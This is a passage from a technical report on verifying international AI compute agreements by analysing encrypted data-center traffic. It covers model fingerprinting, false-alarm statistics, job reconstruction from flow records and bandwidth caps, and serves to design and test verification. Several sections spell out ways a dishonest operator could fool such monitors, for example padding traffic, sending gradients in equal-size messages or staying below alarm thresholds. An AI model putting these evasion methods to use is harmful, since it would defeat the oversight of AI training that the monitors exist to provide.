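For most other models, sending at least five tokens at a time removed most of the risk. McDonald and Bar Or judged that random padding probably made the attack impractical with current techniques, even though the score remained high.

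### Which model is running

In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) asked which model produced the traffic, which is closer to what an inspector would want to know. They ran ten open models with roughly 3 to 15 billion parameters on their own server and sent each of 60 prompts to every model 100 times. A classifier then had to identify the model from the traffic carrying its answers to prompts that were not in the classifier's training data. The table gives the classifier's accuracy with different groups of features. Guessing would be right 10 percent of the time.

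| Features | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| All 168 features | 95.7 |
| Bursts | 94.2 |
| Packet sizes | 87.8 |
| Timing | 66.5 |
| Order of packets | 48.0 |
| Rate | 47.8 |
| Total volume and direction | 30.2 |

The paper's abstract gives a higher overall figure, 97.7 percent, which does not match these detailed results. Accuracy was still 92 percent with 20 models to choose from. In a separate test, rewording the prompts with added instructions lowered accuracy from 93 to about 70 percent.

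Much of the signal may come from the serving software rather than the model. The smallest burst in an answer was almost constant for each model and took eight different values across the ten models. Pouryousef and colleagues suggest that this reflects details such as how the server ends a stream. The classifier could also separate two models built on the same base model. An inspector who recognized a model this way might lose track of it after an update to the serving software.

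The researchers next tried to identify the kind of request, such as summarizing a text or writing code. Using only the answers, the classifier was right 67 percent of the time for six categories, compared with 17 percent for guessing. For teams of AI agents working together, it identified which of ten types of task they were doing about 85 percent of the time. Without any information about size, it was still right 54 to 59 percent of the time, based on the timing of the exchanges between the agents and the model. All these tests were closed-world.

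### When totals are enough

Given only the total number of bytes, a classifier picked the correct web page out of 128 in 80 percent of cases. It picked the correct language model out of ten in 23 percent of cases when the total covered only the answers. A web page contains roughly the same files at each visit, so its size is stable and usually differs from that of other pages. The size of a chatbot's answer depends mainly on the question, so the same model produces many different totals and different models produce similar ones. When Pouryousef and colleagues gave the classifier the number of bytes in each burst instead, it identified the correct model in 87 percent of cases.

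Total time can also reveal information about a secret that determines how long the work takes. McDonald and Bar Or describe a 2024 attack by Tianchen Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie, who estimated the number of tokens in an answer from the total response time. Some languages need more tokens than others for the same text, so the estimate could reveal the language of a translation. Reconstructing the words, however, requires the size of almost every message, and even sending tokens in pairs considerably hinders this.

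A byte counter is therefore useful to an inspector only for questions whose answer determines the volume of traffic. Whether gradients are being synchronized may be one such question, because a conventional training run exchanges the same number of gradients in every cycle. A byte counter is not useful for identifying the model behind a stream of answers, and flow records would not help much either, because they leave out the bursts.

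Traffic totals are also harder to disguise than individual packets. Padding can only add bytes, so a prover cannot use it to make a link carrying a training run look quiet. To hide the run, the prover would have to send less data, move the data to a link nobody records, or keep its permitted traffic high enough at all times that training would not stand out.

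## Why fingerprinting accuracy falls outside the laboratory

Most website-fingerprinting experiments train and test a classifier on recordings from the same period, browser and network. A real eavesdropper rarely has recordings that match the victim's so closely. The Tor Project's *A Critique of Website Traffic Fingerprinting Attacks* argued in 2013 that attacks with high scores in a closed world fail in an open one, and researchers have since measured how far accuracy falls. An inspector would face similar mismatches in a data center, where operators update software, install new models and run several jobs at once.

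### Changing one condition at a time

In *A Critical Evaluation of Website Fingerprinting Attacks* (2014), Juarez, Afroz and colleagues trained a classifier on visits to 100 popular home pages over Tor. They then tested it on new visits recorded with one condition changed. The table compares its accuracy, in percent, with and without the change.

| Change between training and testing | Unchanged conditions | After the change |
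|---|---|---|
| Tor Browser 3.5 to 3.5.2.1 | 76.4 | 72.4 |
| Tor Browser 3.5.2.1 to 2.4.7 | 79.6 | 6.5 |
| Singapore to New York | 76.4 | 68.5 |
| Leuven to New York | 67.0 | 8.8 |
| A second page starts loading half a second later | 77.1 | 9.8 |

A minor browser update had little effect on accuracy, but a major one made the classifier useless. The type of network mattered more than the distance between cities. The Singapore and New York machines were in data centers owned by the same company, while the Leuven machine was on a university network. When two page loads overlapped, the researchers counted an answer as correct if it named either page. Accuracy still stayed near 8 percent, even when the second page started five seconds after the first and left almost a third of the first page's traffic undisturbed.

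Pages also change over time, and accuracy fell below 50 percent within ten days. During one set of recordings, Google put a Valentine's Day drawing on its home page, and the size of the page's traffic jumped.

The classifier also did badly on real browsing. Juarez and colleagues trained it on the 100 home pages and tested it on pages that three people had visited. It identified 97 of the 824 visits to sites in its training data, partly because people often open pages other than the home page. It also had no "unknown" label, so it matched every page outside its training data to the most similar page in it.

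Each of these failures could happen in a data center. A software update can change a model's timing, as the patch to the serving program SGLang did under confidential computing. Moving to a cluster with a different network layout is like the move from Leuven to New York. If a pod trains one model while it serves another, their traffic mixes on the link, as traffic from two web pages does. A classifier trained only on existing model architectures would have to match a new architecture to one of those, and might label a new way of training as inference.

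Keeping a classifier current is expensive. Juarez and colleagues calculate the number of recordings an attacker needs as

recordings = pages × versions of each page × recordings per version

and the attacker has to repeat the work whenever the recordings go stale. For an inspector, 20 kinds of workload on five software versions and four types of cluster, with ten recordings of each, would require 4,000 reference runs. Every new software version would add 800.

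### Tests on real Tor users

Researchers cannot normally label real Tor traffic, because Tor hides which site each user visits. For *Online Website Fingerprinting* (2022), Cherubin, Jansen and Troncoso got around this by running an exit relay, the last of the three computers that Tor traffic normally passes through. The operator of an exit relay can see the name of the site but not who is visiting it. The researchers replaced each name with an irreversible code to protect users. The classifier predicted the site for each visit before training on that visit, which kept it up to date.

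One week of observation in July 2020 covered 3.9 million visits to 671,149 sites. The classifier was more than 95 percent accurate at recognizing five popular sites, less than 80 percent accurate with 25, and about 60 percent accurate with 100.

Training on artificial traffic made the results much worse. In a second week of measurements, the researchers compared a classifier trained on automated visits with one trained on real visits. Average precision, which summarizes the precision-recall curve and is 1 for a perfect classifier, was 0.03 with the automated visits and 0.52 with the real ones. The 0.52 was the best result from ten randomly chosen groups of five sites, and some other groups scored as low as 0.02 with the same method. An inspector who trained a classifier only on demonstration runs could have the same problem when classifying an operator's everyday work.

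On a list that included less popular sites, the classifier was right about 60 percent of the time overall, but it missed more than three-quarters of the visits to 262 of the 307 sites that appeared. A few popular, easily recognized sites raised the average. One had over 15,000 visits and almost no errors, and the researchers suspect those visits were Tor Browser checking for updates. In a data center, a standard job that runs thousands of times a day could raise a monitor's overall accuracy in the same way.

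Cherubin and colleagues also recorded the same artificial visits at both ends of the Tor connection. A classifier trained at the exit identified 52.2 percent of visits to 750 sites when tested there, but only 34.1 percent when tested at the entry. With five sites, accuracy fell only from 91.2 to 86.4 percent. A verifier who makes reference recordings at a server and then monitors the links between pods should expect some loss of accuracy too.

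### Classifiers that learn the wrong thing

A classifier can also score well for reasons unrelated to the traffic pattern. This has been a particular problem for classifiers that read each packet's raw bytes, including the headers and encrypted payload.

In *SoK*, Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues (2025) examined the recordings that researchers commonly use to test such classifiers. In four popular collections of supposedly encrypted traffic, between 69.7 and 98.9 percent of the sessions were unencrypted. The researchers then assembled CipherSpectrum, a collection of 120,000 sessions from 40 sites, all encrypted with current methods.

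Researchers tested two leading classifiers, ET-BERT and YaTC, on ten sites at a time, using part of the CipherSpectrum dataset and an older, fully encrypted one. In 348 experiments, they hid different parts of the packets and retrained the classifiers each time. With nothing hidden, ET-BERT was 96 percent accurate and YaTC 90 percent. With hardware addresses, network addresses and port numbers hidden, ET-BERT's accuracy fell to 51 percent and YaTC's to 62 percent. Both classifiers had relied heavily on the server's address, which would not help them identify traffic from servers absent from the training data.

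Some earlier researchers had claimed that encryption leaves faint patterns in the ciphertext. Wickramasinghe and colleagues tested this by giving the classifiers only the encrypted payload. ET-BERT did no better than guessing. YaTC scored between 22 and 38 percent, but it scored higher when the researchers replaced every encrypted byte with the same value, so it had been using the payload's length.

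*The Sweet Danger of Sugar* (Zhao, Dettori and colleagues, 2025) describes another shortcut. Many studies randomly split individual packets between training and test data, so packets from the same connection appeared in both. TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic, numbers the data in each connection from a random starting point. Packets from one connection therefore have similar numbers, and a classifier can match a test packet to a training packet and copy its label.

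Zhao and colleagues examined models with reported accuracy of up to 98 percent on various tasks. They had five of the models identify which of 120 websites a single packet came from, and never split a connection's packets between the training and test sets. Accuracy ranged from 28 to 44 percent. These models first learn a general representation of traffic from unlabeled recordings. When the researchers fixed this representation and trained only the final classification step, accuracy fell to between 2 and 30 percent. Their own model, which reads only packet headers, scored 71 percent in this test, but a simple classifier without this pretraining did as well or better.

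Encrypted traffic still contains genuine patterns. *When Handshakes Go Dark* (2026) reports that the LEXNet classifier was 85 to 87 percent accurate on CipherSpectrum after server names were removed from the data. The paper attributes most of the useful information in strongly encrypted web traffic to the sequence of packets.

Cluster traffic has its own identifiers, including network addresses, the SPI in an IPsec or PSP packet, packet numbers and the sender's clock readings. A classifier could use them to recognize a particular run instead of learning what training traffic looks like. Splitting the data randomly by hour would make this worse, because similar hours from the same run could end up in both the classifier's training and test sets. The classifier might also learn to recognize the site. If all the training workloads were recorded on one cluster and all the inference workloads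 on another, it could get a perfect score from differences between the clusters' switches.

### When most alarms are false

Most of a monitor's alarms can be false even when its error rate is low. In one test, Juarez and colleagues monitored four pages and let the user visit any of about 35,000. The classifier detected 80 percent of visits to those four pages and raised a false alarm on 2.6 percent of other visits. If users had been equally likely to visit any page, only about 0.4 percent of the alarms would have been correct. The share rose to 53 percent with visit frequencies taken from real users, because the four pages were among the most popular on the web.

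Wang, in *High Precision Open-World Website Fingerprinting* (2020), built this effect into the measure of success. In a simplified form for a monitor with a single rule to enforce, the share of alarms that are correct is

precision = *D* / (*D* + *r* × *F*)

where *D* is the detection rate, *F* is the false-alarm rate and *r* is the number of lawful cases for each violation. For *r* = 1,000, the best earlier attack Wang tested had a precision of 0.14. He raised precision to at least 0.86 by rejecting alarms about which the classifier was unsure. This also made it miss more visits, and he set a minimum detection rate of 20 percent.

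Suppose a verifier monitors 10,000 pods and judges each one every hour. This gives 240,000 judgements a day. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, the verifier gets about 240 false alarms. If one pod breaks the rule all day and the monitor catches 95 percent of its hours, it adds about 23 true alarms:

23 / (23 + 240) ≈ 9 percent

If 20 pods break the rule, they add 456 true alarms, and about 66 percent of all alarms are true. The monitor is equally accurate in both cases, so the verifier cannot judge how likely an alarm is to be true without estimating how common violations are.

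### Combining hours and pods

The verifier can do much better by waiting for several alarms from the same pod. A day contains 276 possible pairs of hours. If false alarms are independent, the chance that a lawful pod raises at least two in a day is about

276 × 0.001² ≈ 0.00027

or fewer than three pods a day out of 10,000. The table shows the effect of different thresholds when one pod breaks the rule all day.

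| Alarms needed in one day | Lawful pods flagged per day | Share of flagged pods that broke the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 237 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 2.7 | 27% |
| 3 | 0.02 | 98% |

The pod that breaks the rule reaches the three-alarm threshold almost every day. Even if the prover disguised the traffic so well that the monitor recognized only 10 percent of the pod's hours, the pod would still reach the threshold on about 44 percent of days, and would do so at least once in 98 percent of weeks. Wang makes a similar argument about people who visit the same website repeatedly.

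These figures hold only if the false alarms are independent, and often they would not be. Suppose all 240 false alarms come from ten pods running an unusual but lawful job, perhaps a scientific simulation, that sets off the monitor every hour. The hourly false-alarm rate is still 0.1 percent, but all ten pods pass the three-alarm threshold every day, along with the one that broke the rule. Only one flagged pod in 11, again about 9 percent, actually broke the rule, and waiting for more alarms would not improve that share.

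The verifier could investigate the simulation once and then ignore its pattern. This would reduce the verifier's work but give the prover a pattern to copy. The verifier should therefore limit the exemption to particular pods and dates, and check occasionally that the same job is still running.

The verifier can similarly combine results across pods. In an average hour, about ten of the 10,000 pods raise false alarms, and if these are independent, the number usually stays between 4 and 16. Twenty pods breaking the rule together would raise it to about 29, which the verifier would notice within an hour, but a single violating pod would not stand out. A software update that raised the false-alarm rate from 0.1 to 0.3 percent would also push the number to about 30, without any violation. To distinguish violations from the effects of an update, the verifier could check whether the flagged pods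 exchange traffic with each other, as they would in a shared training run, and whether the operator had just installed an update.

### How inspecting a data center differs

These web experiments are in one way too favorable to the verifier, because nobody was trying to deceive the classifier. A prover could build a copy of the monitor, try out disguises until one worked and only then start the violation. If three alarms trigger an investigation, the prover could also stay below that threshold by training for only two hours a day. It would lose eleven-twelfths of the available time, so the threshold still has some value, but a better disguise would allow longer sessions.

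In other ways the verifier is better off than an eavesdropper. Juarez and colleagues criticize earlier studies for assuming that the attacker can reproduce the victim's setup. A treaty could make this assumption true by requiring the prover to declare its software versions, announce updates in advance and keep a fixed configuration between inspections. The verifier could also ask for reference runs on the same machines. The verifier should choose the settings and time of these runs, because the prover could otherwise run the reference job in an unusual way so that a secret run would not resemble it.

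Declarations can help sort true alarms from false ones. In *Website Fingerprinting with Website Oracles*, Pulls and Dahlberg (2020) studied an attacker with access to a "website oracle", a source that reveals whether anyone on Tor visited a particular site at a particular time. The attacker can discard an alarm if nobody visited the site then. In simulations, this significantly improved the *Deep Fingerprinting* attack against five defenses. A verifier could similarly compare each alarm with the work the prover declared for that pod and hour. The prover's job schedule is weaker evidence than the oracle, because the prover writes it. Alarms that contradict the schedule deserve attention, but those that agree with it still need occasional checks by other means.

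Cherubin and colleagues found that fingerprinting was highly accurate with five popular sites, which is somewhat encouraging for a verifier who only needs to recognize large-scale training. However, a data center also runs workloads that nobody has recorded.

### An evaluation protocol for a treaty body

A treaty body could require a traffic monitor to pass the tests below before accepting it. Each test excludes a whole category of recordings from the training data and uses it only for testing.

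| Test | What the developers leave out of training |
|---|---|
| Software update | All recordings made with the newest drivers, communication libraries and training or serving programs |
| New architecture | All recordings of one family of models |
| Mixed workloads | All recordings in which several jobs share a link |
| New site | All recordings from one cluster, preferably one with a different operator and network layout |
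| New measuring point | All recordings from one type of tap or counter |

The treaty body could organize the evaluation as follows:

1. An independent laboratory collects the recordings from several operators and withholds the test data from the developers. The lawful recordings include everyday work in its usual proportions, as well as the jobs most likely to resemble training, such as large simulations and backups.
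2. The developers fix the alarm threshold and the rule for combining hours and pods before the laboratory runs any test.
3. The laboratory keeps all recordings of one job on the same side of the division between training and test data. It repeats each test after hiding addresses, key numbers, packet numbers and clock readings. A large drop in accuracy would mean that the monitor had learned to recognize particular machines or runs.
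4. The laboratory compares the monitor with a simple rule based on total bytes. If the simple rule does as well, the treaty body should prefer it, because inspectors from both sides can understand and check it.
5. A separate team, with full knowledge of the monitor, tries to hide a training run of the forbidden size. The laboratory reports how often the team succeeds and how much the disguise slows the run.
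6. The laboratory reports detection and false alarms separately for each test and each type of workload, since an average could hide a complete failure on one of them. It also calculates the expected number of false alarms per day across all monitored pods, and the precision for several assumed numbers of violations.
7. The approval expires after a fixed period or a major change in software or hardware, whichever comes first. Until the laboratory has repeated the tests, the verifier treats alarms only as a reason to ask questions.

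The laboratory will need a great deal of lawful traffic to measure a low false-alarm rate. If it observes *n* independent cases without a false alarm, it can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*, so showing that the rate is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 independent hours. Two hundred jobs that each run for 150 hours would supply 30,000 hours of recordings, but if each job either always sets off the monitor or never does, they count as only 200 independent cases. Even if none of them set it off, the laboratory could claim only that fewer than 1.5 percent of such jobs would cause false alarms.

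## What flow records from production training clusters show

Companies that run large clusters record their internal traffic to find faulty cables, switches and network adapters. Several have published findings from real training jobs on hundreds or thousands of accelerators. Their methods rarely rely on packet contents, so an inspector could apply some of them to encrypted traffic.

### A few large flows in short bursts

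*RDMA over Ethernet for Distributed AI Training at Meta Scale* (Gangidi, Miao and colleagues, 2024) describes clusters in which every GPU has its own network adapter. Meta keeps the traffic between GPUs on a separate "backend" network, while training data, checkpoints and logs travel on a "frontend" network. A recording of the backend therefore contains little except exchanges between GPUs.

Each GPU communicates over only a few connections. In Meta's 128-GPU jobs, each GPU used an average of four queue pairs for an all-reduce and 15 for an all-to-all. The traffic switches on and off within milliseconds, and a single flow can fill an adapter's capacity during a burst. @Scale's *Alibaba HPN*, a summary of a talk on Alibaba's training network, contrasts training with ordinary cloud computing, which generates millions of small flows of, say, less than 10 Gb/s. Training produces a few periodic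 bursts on each server, at speeds such as 400 Gb/s.

The number of flows partly reflects a software setting. Meta's communication library divides the messages between two adapters among several queue pairs to spread traffic over more paths. Meta used four queue pairs for ranking models, which choose what to show users, and 16 for language models. Some of the extra queue pairs had identical port numbers, so a flow record based on addresses and ports would have counted them as one. An inspector would do better to count the GPUs that communicate with each other. That number stays small even in huge jobs. Meta trained a version of Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs, but its largest collective operations involve only hundreds.

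Meta's data on the largest jobs is limited. The company surveyed about 30,000 training jobs from late 2023 and found that message sizes varied a lot between models, but the survey excluded jobs with more than 128 GPUs, which included the language models. Gangidi and colleagues argue that the results still apply to larger jobs because collective operations grow more slowly than jobs do.

The load on each link depends heavily on how the switches choose paths. In a Meta benchmark with 16 uplinks (the links from a rack's switch to the rest of the network), routing that assigned flows roughly at random loaded the uplinks to between 40 and 90 percent of capacity. A central controller that planned the paths loaded every uplink to 80 percent. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026), which draws on two years of production use, describes switches that balance traffic so evenly that any difference between uplinks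 suggests a fault. On such a network, an inspector could estimate total uplink traffic by recording one uplink and multiplying by the number of uplinks, if the prover had not programmed the switches to keep some traffic off the recorded one.

Meta's scheduler places each job to minimize traffic between sections of the cluster, so taps on the links between sections could miss much of a job's traffic even when nobody is trying to hide it.

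### How regular the steps are

Within one training step, the traffic follows the order of the computation. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) reports measurements from one step of a model with 145 billion parameters. The GPUs processed the batch in *m* smaller portions, called micro-batches, and each portion passed forward and then backward through the model. The number of blocks of communication was therefore

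blocks per step = 2*m*

so a step with 16 micro-batches has 32 blocks, with pauses for computation. Each block contained several tensor-parallel exchanges and one pipeline transfer. Operators usually keep tensor parallelism inside a server, so a network switch would mainly see the pipeline transfers, followed by the gradient synchronization at the end of the step.

The same combinations of flows also recur. *Supercharging Packet-level Network Simulation of Large Model Training via Memoization and Fast-Forwarding* (2026) analyzes a real trace from the training of an 18-billion-parameter model on 256 A100 GPUs. It found 65,870 moments when several flows competed for the same links, but only 1,488 different combinations of flows and links. Each combination occurred about 44 times on average.

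Operators rely on this regularity to find faults. *SkeletonHunter* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a production system that monitors the paths training traffic keeps using and located network failures with 95.7 percent accuracy. *FlowPulse* (2025) describes a method in which each switch independently checks for small departures from the usual timing of a collective operation. In preliminary tests on a network with 32 rack-level switches, the method found a single link that corrupted 1.5 percent of its traffic. An inspector with access to only one switch might therefore recognize the timing pattern of a training run.

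The rhythm is not perfectly steady. In *Holmes*, Yao, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured training on tens of thousands of GPUs at Tencent and found that some steps took more than twice as long as normal. A monitor built for a fixed interval would lose track at those steps, so it should allow for exceptions to the usual interval. Patterns also differ between jobs. Gangidi and colleagues note that many of Meta's jobs are experiments, which makes their traffic hard to predict.

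### Reconstructing jobs with LLMPrism

*LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) goes furthest in working out from flow records what a cluster is doing. The researchers, from the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Huawei Cloud, wanted to diagnose slow training jobs on a platform that rents GPUs to many customers. The platform's engineers start with about as little information as an inspector would. They know which machines each customer has rented, but not how many jobs the customer runs or how it divides them among the GPUs.

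The switches copy parts of passing packets to a storage server, which produces the flow records. Each record contains the start time, duration, size, source and destination addresses, and the switches on the route. LLMPrism also needs a list of the GPUs and the server each one belongs to.

**Separating jobs.** LLMPrism takes one minute of records and puts any two GPUs that exchange data into the same group. Suppose a job uses three servers with eight GPUs each, and each GPU communicates only with the GPU in the same position in the other servers. The records then produce eight groups of three, because the traffic inside each server never reaches a switch. LLMPrism compares the servers that each pair of groups occupies:

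overlap = servers in both groups / servers in either group

LLMPrism merges groups of GPUs if their server overlap is exactly 1. For example, eight groups that all occupy the same three servers become one job with 24 GPUs. On an internal cluster with 2,880 GPUs, LLMPrism found 19 jobs, and the researchers confirmed the result with the people running those jobs.

**Finding the parallel groups.** LLMPrism next works out whether each pair of GPUs is passing results along a pipeline or synchronizing gradients. The gaps between flows are shorter within a step than between steps, so LLMPrism divides the records into steps using a statistical test for sudden changes in the gaps. It then counts the different flow sizes in each step. Pipeline transfers between two GPUs are all the same size, whereas gradient synchronization usually uses several sizes. If the most common count across steps is one,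 LLMPrism labels the pair as pipeline parallel. Otherwise, it labels the pair as data parallel.

Missing records and retransmitted packets cause some labeling errors. LLMPrism corrects them with the rule that if GPU A synchronizes gradients with B, and B with C, then A and C belong to the same data-parallel group. Using one minute of records from five jobs with 1,024 GPUs each, it labeled 96 percent of GPU pairs correctly without this rule and 100 percent with it.

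Each training step ends with a burst of gradient synchronization, so LLMPrism marks the end of each burst as the end of a step. It treats the gaps between communications as computation. For one 1,024-GPU job, the researchers compared the resulting timeline with logs and a software profiler running inside the job. The error stayed within 0.3 percent, or up to 30 milliseconds in a ten-second step.

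The platform, which serves hundreds of internal users and partner companies, has used LLMPrism since October 2024. Engineers manually confirmed most of the slowdowns it reported. In one case, gradient flows through some switches averaged 30 to 60 Gb/s instead of the normal 100 to 180 Gb/s. But the accuracy figures come from only a few internal jobs, because the researchers could not check the rest without compromising customers' privacy.

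### What a dishonest customer could change

The customers had no reason to disguise their traffic, but a prover who did could easily exploit LLMPrism's rules. If two unrelated jobs each consisted of eight groups, as in the example above, eight dummy flows that each linked a different pair of groups would make them look like one job. A prover hiding a large run would benefit more from making it look like several separate jobs. Groups of GPUs that exchanged gradients once an hour would look like separate jobs in most one-minute windows. A verifier could use longer windows, but these would also merge unrelated jobs that used the same GPUs at different times.

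A prover could also send its gradients in messages of equal size, perhaps with a little padding. Each pair would then have only one flow size per step, so LLMPrism would label it as pipeline parallel. The correction rule would not help because it starts from pairs already labeled as data parallel. Without such pairs, LLMPrism also could not mark where each step ends. A more robust method might use the total volume exchanged in each step, which is harder to disguise.

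The server map is another weak point, because a verifier would have to check the prover's map against the actual cables, whereas Huawei's engineers already had an accurate one. Meta goes further and interprets its flow counters using job placements taken directly from its scheduler. A verifier could ask for the job schedule too, but should compare it with groups reconstructed independently from the traffic.

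### The same records on an encrypted network

LLMPrism needs data on which GPUs communicate, but not the gradients they exchange. Whether an inspector can get this data from encrypted traffic depends on the encryption protocol and where the inspector records the traffic, as the table shows. The last column is inferred from how LLMPrism works, since its developers did not test it on encrypted traffic.

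| Where the records come from | What remains | What an LLMPrism-style analysis could do |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a switch, with MACsec on the cables | All the flow data | Everything |
| A switch or cable tap, with PSP between adapters | Adapter addresses, times and the size of each connection's traffic | Nearly everything |
| A switch or cable tap, with transport-mode IPsec between adapters | Adapter addresses, times and total volume between each pair | Separate jobs and find steps; distinguish parallel groups less reliably |
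| A tap on one server's cable, with MACsec | Size and time of frames, but not their final destination | Find the rhythm of that server; link servers only by comparing bursts |
| Between two gateways, with tunnel-mode IPsec | Times and volume of the combined traffic | Perhaps find the rhythm of one dominant job |
| Anywhere on a constant-rate tunnel | The tunnel's endpoints and rate | Neither find steps nor measure real volume |
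| Byte counters on switch ports | Volume per port and interval | Find steps only if the readings are several times more frequent than the steps |

Transport-mode IPsec can combine several queue pairs under one SPI, so the inspector would have to use pauses to divide the traffic between two adapters into flows, and could not separate overlapping transfers. The inspector could still group GPUs into jobs, because that requires only the addresses.

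The method also assumes that each address belongs to one GPU. If all the GPUs in a server shared an encrypted connection, the records would show only which servers communicate. The inspector could still find jobs that occupied whole servers, but two jobs sharing a server would look like one.

### Why inference can look similar

Operators increasingly use the same kinds of network for inference. *Astral* (Meng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Tencent infrastructure that has supported training and inference for several customers. Meta (2026) says that serving frontier models, like training them, depends on fast networks between GPUs. Zhou's lecture slides, *RDMA over Ethernet for Distributed Training at Meta Scale* (2025), list two features of modern inference among the reasons for faster adapters and switches: massive-scale expert parallelism, and separate machines for reading prompts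 and generating answers. The DeepSeek system that Cankaya describes separates the two stages in this way.

With expert parallelism, each layer that contains experts requires two exchanges, one to send each token's data to the chosen experts and one to return their results. A model with 50 such layers would make 100 exchanges for each round of output tokens. The forward pass of training involves the same exchanges, so regular bursts between many servers are consistent with either training or inference.

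Processing prompts and generating answers on separate servers adds another kind of traffic, because the first group must send its intermediate results, known as the key-value cache, to the second. Long prompts produce large transfers, and a service with many users produces them continually.

LLMPrism would probably misclassify some of this traffic as training. It has only two labels, and it labels a pair of GPUs data parallel whenever flow sizes within a step vary. Cache transfers vary in size with prompt length, so they would often get that label. Jiang and colleagues tested LLMPrism only on training jobs, so their tests could not have revealed this problem.

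To tell training from inference, an inspector would need to look at the direction and timing of traffic as well as its amount. Cache transfers run mainly in one direction, from the prompt servers to the answer servers, whereas each GPU in an all-reduce both sends and receives gradients. Conventional training also exchanges the same volume at every step, while traffic from an inference service should rise and fall with the number and length of users' requests. The inspector could check this by comparing internal traffic with the requests entering the building. Steady internal traffic on a night with few requests would need an explanation, though it might be a lawful one, such as a model processing a large stored collection of documents.

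## Calculating how many bytes training and inference must send

When a boundary encloses whole copies of a model, training differs from inference because only training exchanges gradients across it. The size of that exchange depends on the size of the model, so an inspector can calculate it in advance and compare it with the number of bytes that cross the boundary.

### The minimum size of an all-reduce

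Since a gradient has one number per trained weight, Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *The Life of a Token*, give its size as

*M* = number of parameters × bytes per number

Suppose *N* copies of a model each hold a gradient of *M* bytes and need the average. In a common method, the ring all-reduce, the copies form a circle and each divides its gradient into *N* pieces. Each copy passes one piece to its neighbor, which adds its own numbers and passes the sum on. After *N* − 1 rounds, every copy holds one finished piece. The copies then need another *N* − 1 rounds to pass the finished pieces around the circle. Each copy sends *M*/*N* bytes per round, so in total

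bytes sent per copy = 2 × (*N* − 1)/*N* × *M*

With two copies this equals *M*, and with a hundred it is almost 2*M*. *Bandwidth Optimal Pipeline Schedule for Collective Communication* (2023) cites a theorem by Patarasuk and Yuan that in any all-reduce, at least one member must send this much.

The theorem applies when the copies add the gradients themselves. If a separate server or a switch adds them, each copy sends *M* bytes and receives *M* bytes. An inspector who wants a cautious minimum should therefore use *M* in each direction.

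### The DeepSeek-R1 example

Sarbakysh and Moskvin work through the numbers for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per number, its gradients occupy

671 billion × 2 bytes = 1.342 TB

If a training step takes 10 seconds, each copy must send an average of 134 GB per second and receive data at the same rate. A ring all-reduce among many copies would double both rates.

For inference, Sarbakysh and Moskvin take a unit of 72 GPUs that each process 10,000 tokens per second:

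72 × 10,000 tokens per second × 2 bytes per token = 1.44 MB per second

Training therefore sends about 93,000 times as much data as inference. This ratio depends on several assumptions:

- The developer trains all the weights and synchronizes the copies at every step.
- Nobody compresses the gradients.
- The 72 GPUs hold exactly one copy of the model.
- A step takes 10 seconds, which Sarbakysh and Moskvin consider a reasonable order of magnitude.
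- The model handles only text, and its tokens travel without any formatting.

The assumption about step time matters least, because a step would have to last almost 11 days before the gradient traffic fell to 1.44 MB per second. Low-communication methods such as DiLoCo relax the assumptions about compression and synchronization, so those matter much more.

### Three figures for inference traffic

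Other calculations put inference traffic much higher. Cankaya considers a group of 32 servers with 256 GPUs in total. Of these servers, 26 generate answers, each at DeepSeek's published rate of 14,800 tokens per second, for a total of about 385,000 tokens per second. In OpenAI's streaming format, every token arrives with an identifier, the model's name and other labels, so the word "Hello" takes 228 characters. At 250 bytes per token, the group sends 96 MB per second.

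Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes a cap of 1 Gb/s, or 125 MB per second, for a rack of 72 GPUs. The company estimates that such a rack could read at most 450,000 tokens per second. That much text would take 5 to 6 MB per second, including web formatting, but requests full of images could reach 30 to 60 MB per second, the upper end of which is about half the cap.

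The table compares these figures with the training traffic in the DeepSeek-R1 example, which comes to about 1,900 MB per second per GPU.

| Source | What the figure includes | MB per second per GPU | Training sends more by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 10,000 tokens per second, 2 bytes each | 0.02 | 93,000 |
| Cankaya | About 1,500 tokens per second, 250 bytes each | 0.4 | 5,000 |
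| Lucid Computing | A cap with room for images | 1.7 | 1,100 |

Cankaya's GPUs produce fewer tokens than Sarbakysh and Moskvin's, but each token takes up 125 times as many bytes. Most of those bytes are labels that a server outside the pod could add. Whether a lawful service fits under a cap can depend on the format. If a 72-GPU rack produced 10,000 tokens per second per GPU and sent them in OpenAI's format, it would need 180 MB per second, more than Lucid's cap allows.

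### How a cap differs from a classifier

A prover can try to mislead a classifier by disguising its traffic, but a cap limits the number of bytes whatever they contain. The shortest possible time for an exchange is

time = bytes to send / cap

Under Lucid's cap, a copy of DeepSeek-R1 would need about three hours to send its gradients once. Sending them at every step would make training about 1,100 times slower. Padding would slow training further because it would count toward the cap.

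A cap also avoids false alarms. If a lawful job needs more bandwidth than the cap allows, it slows down, and the operator can ask for an exception. The prover can hide its users' activity completely by sending a constant encrypted stream at the maximum rate, without making the cap less effective. For a rack, a constant 1 Gb/s is little bandwidth compared with the 400 Gb/s links that a single server may have.

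However, a cap does not show how the prover uses its allowance. On an encrypted link, the prover could stop serving users and fill the whole allowance with gradients. The verifier therefore has to set the cap too low for the forbidden training run even in that case. The cap also has to cover every link out of the pod, and the verifier has to trust the device that enforces it.

An alarm that goes off above a set byte count falls between the two approaches. It is a very simple classifier, so it can raise false alarms, but padding cannot defeat it.

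### Limits built into chips or cables

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviewed eight proposed AI agreements and found that five restrict bandwidth or latency.

The idea goes back to the Fixed Set, which Kulp and colleagues proposed in 2024 for RAND. Each chip would communicate at full speed only with a preauthorized group of chips, and slowly with all others. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that NVLink already provides the fast connections inside such a group, but that nothing yet enforces the speed limit on connections to chips outside it.

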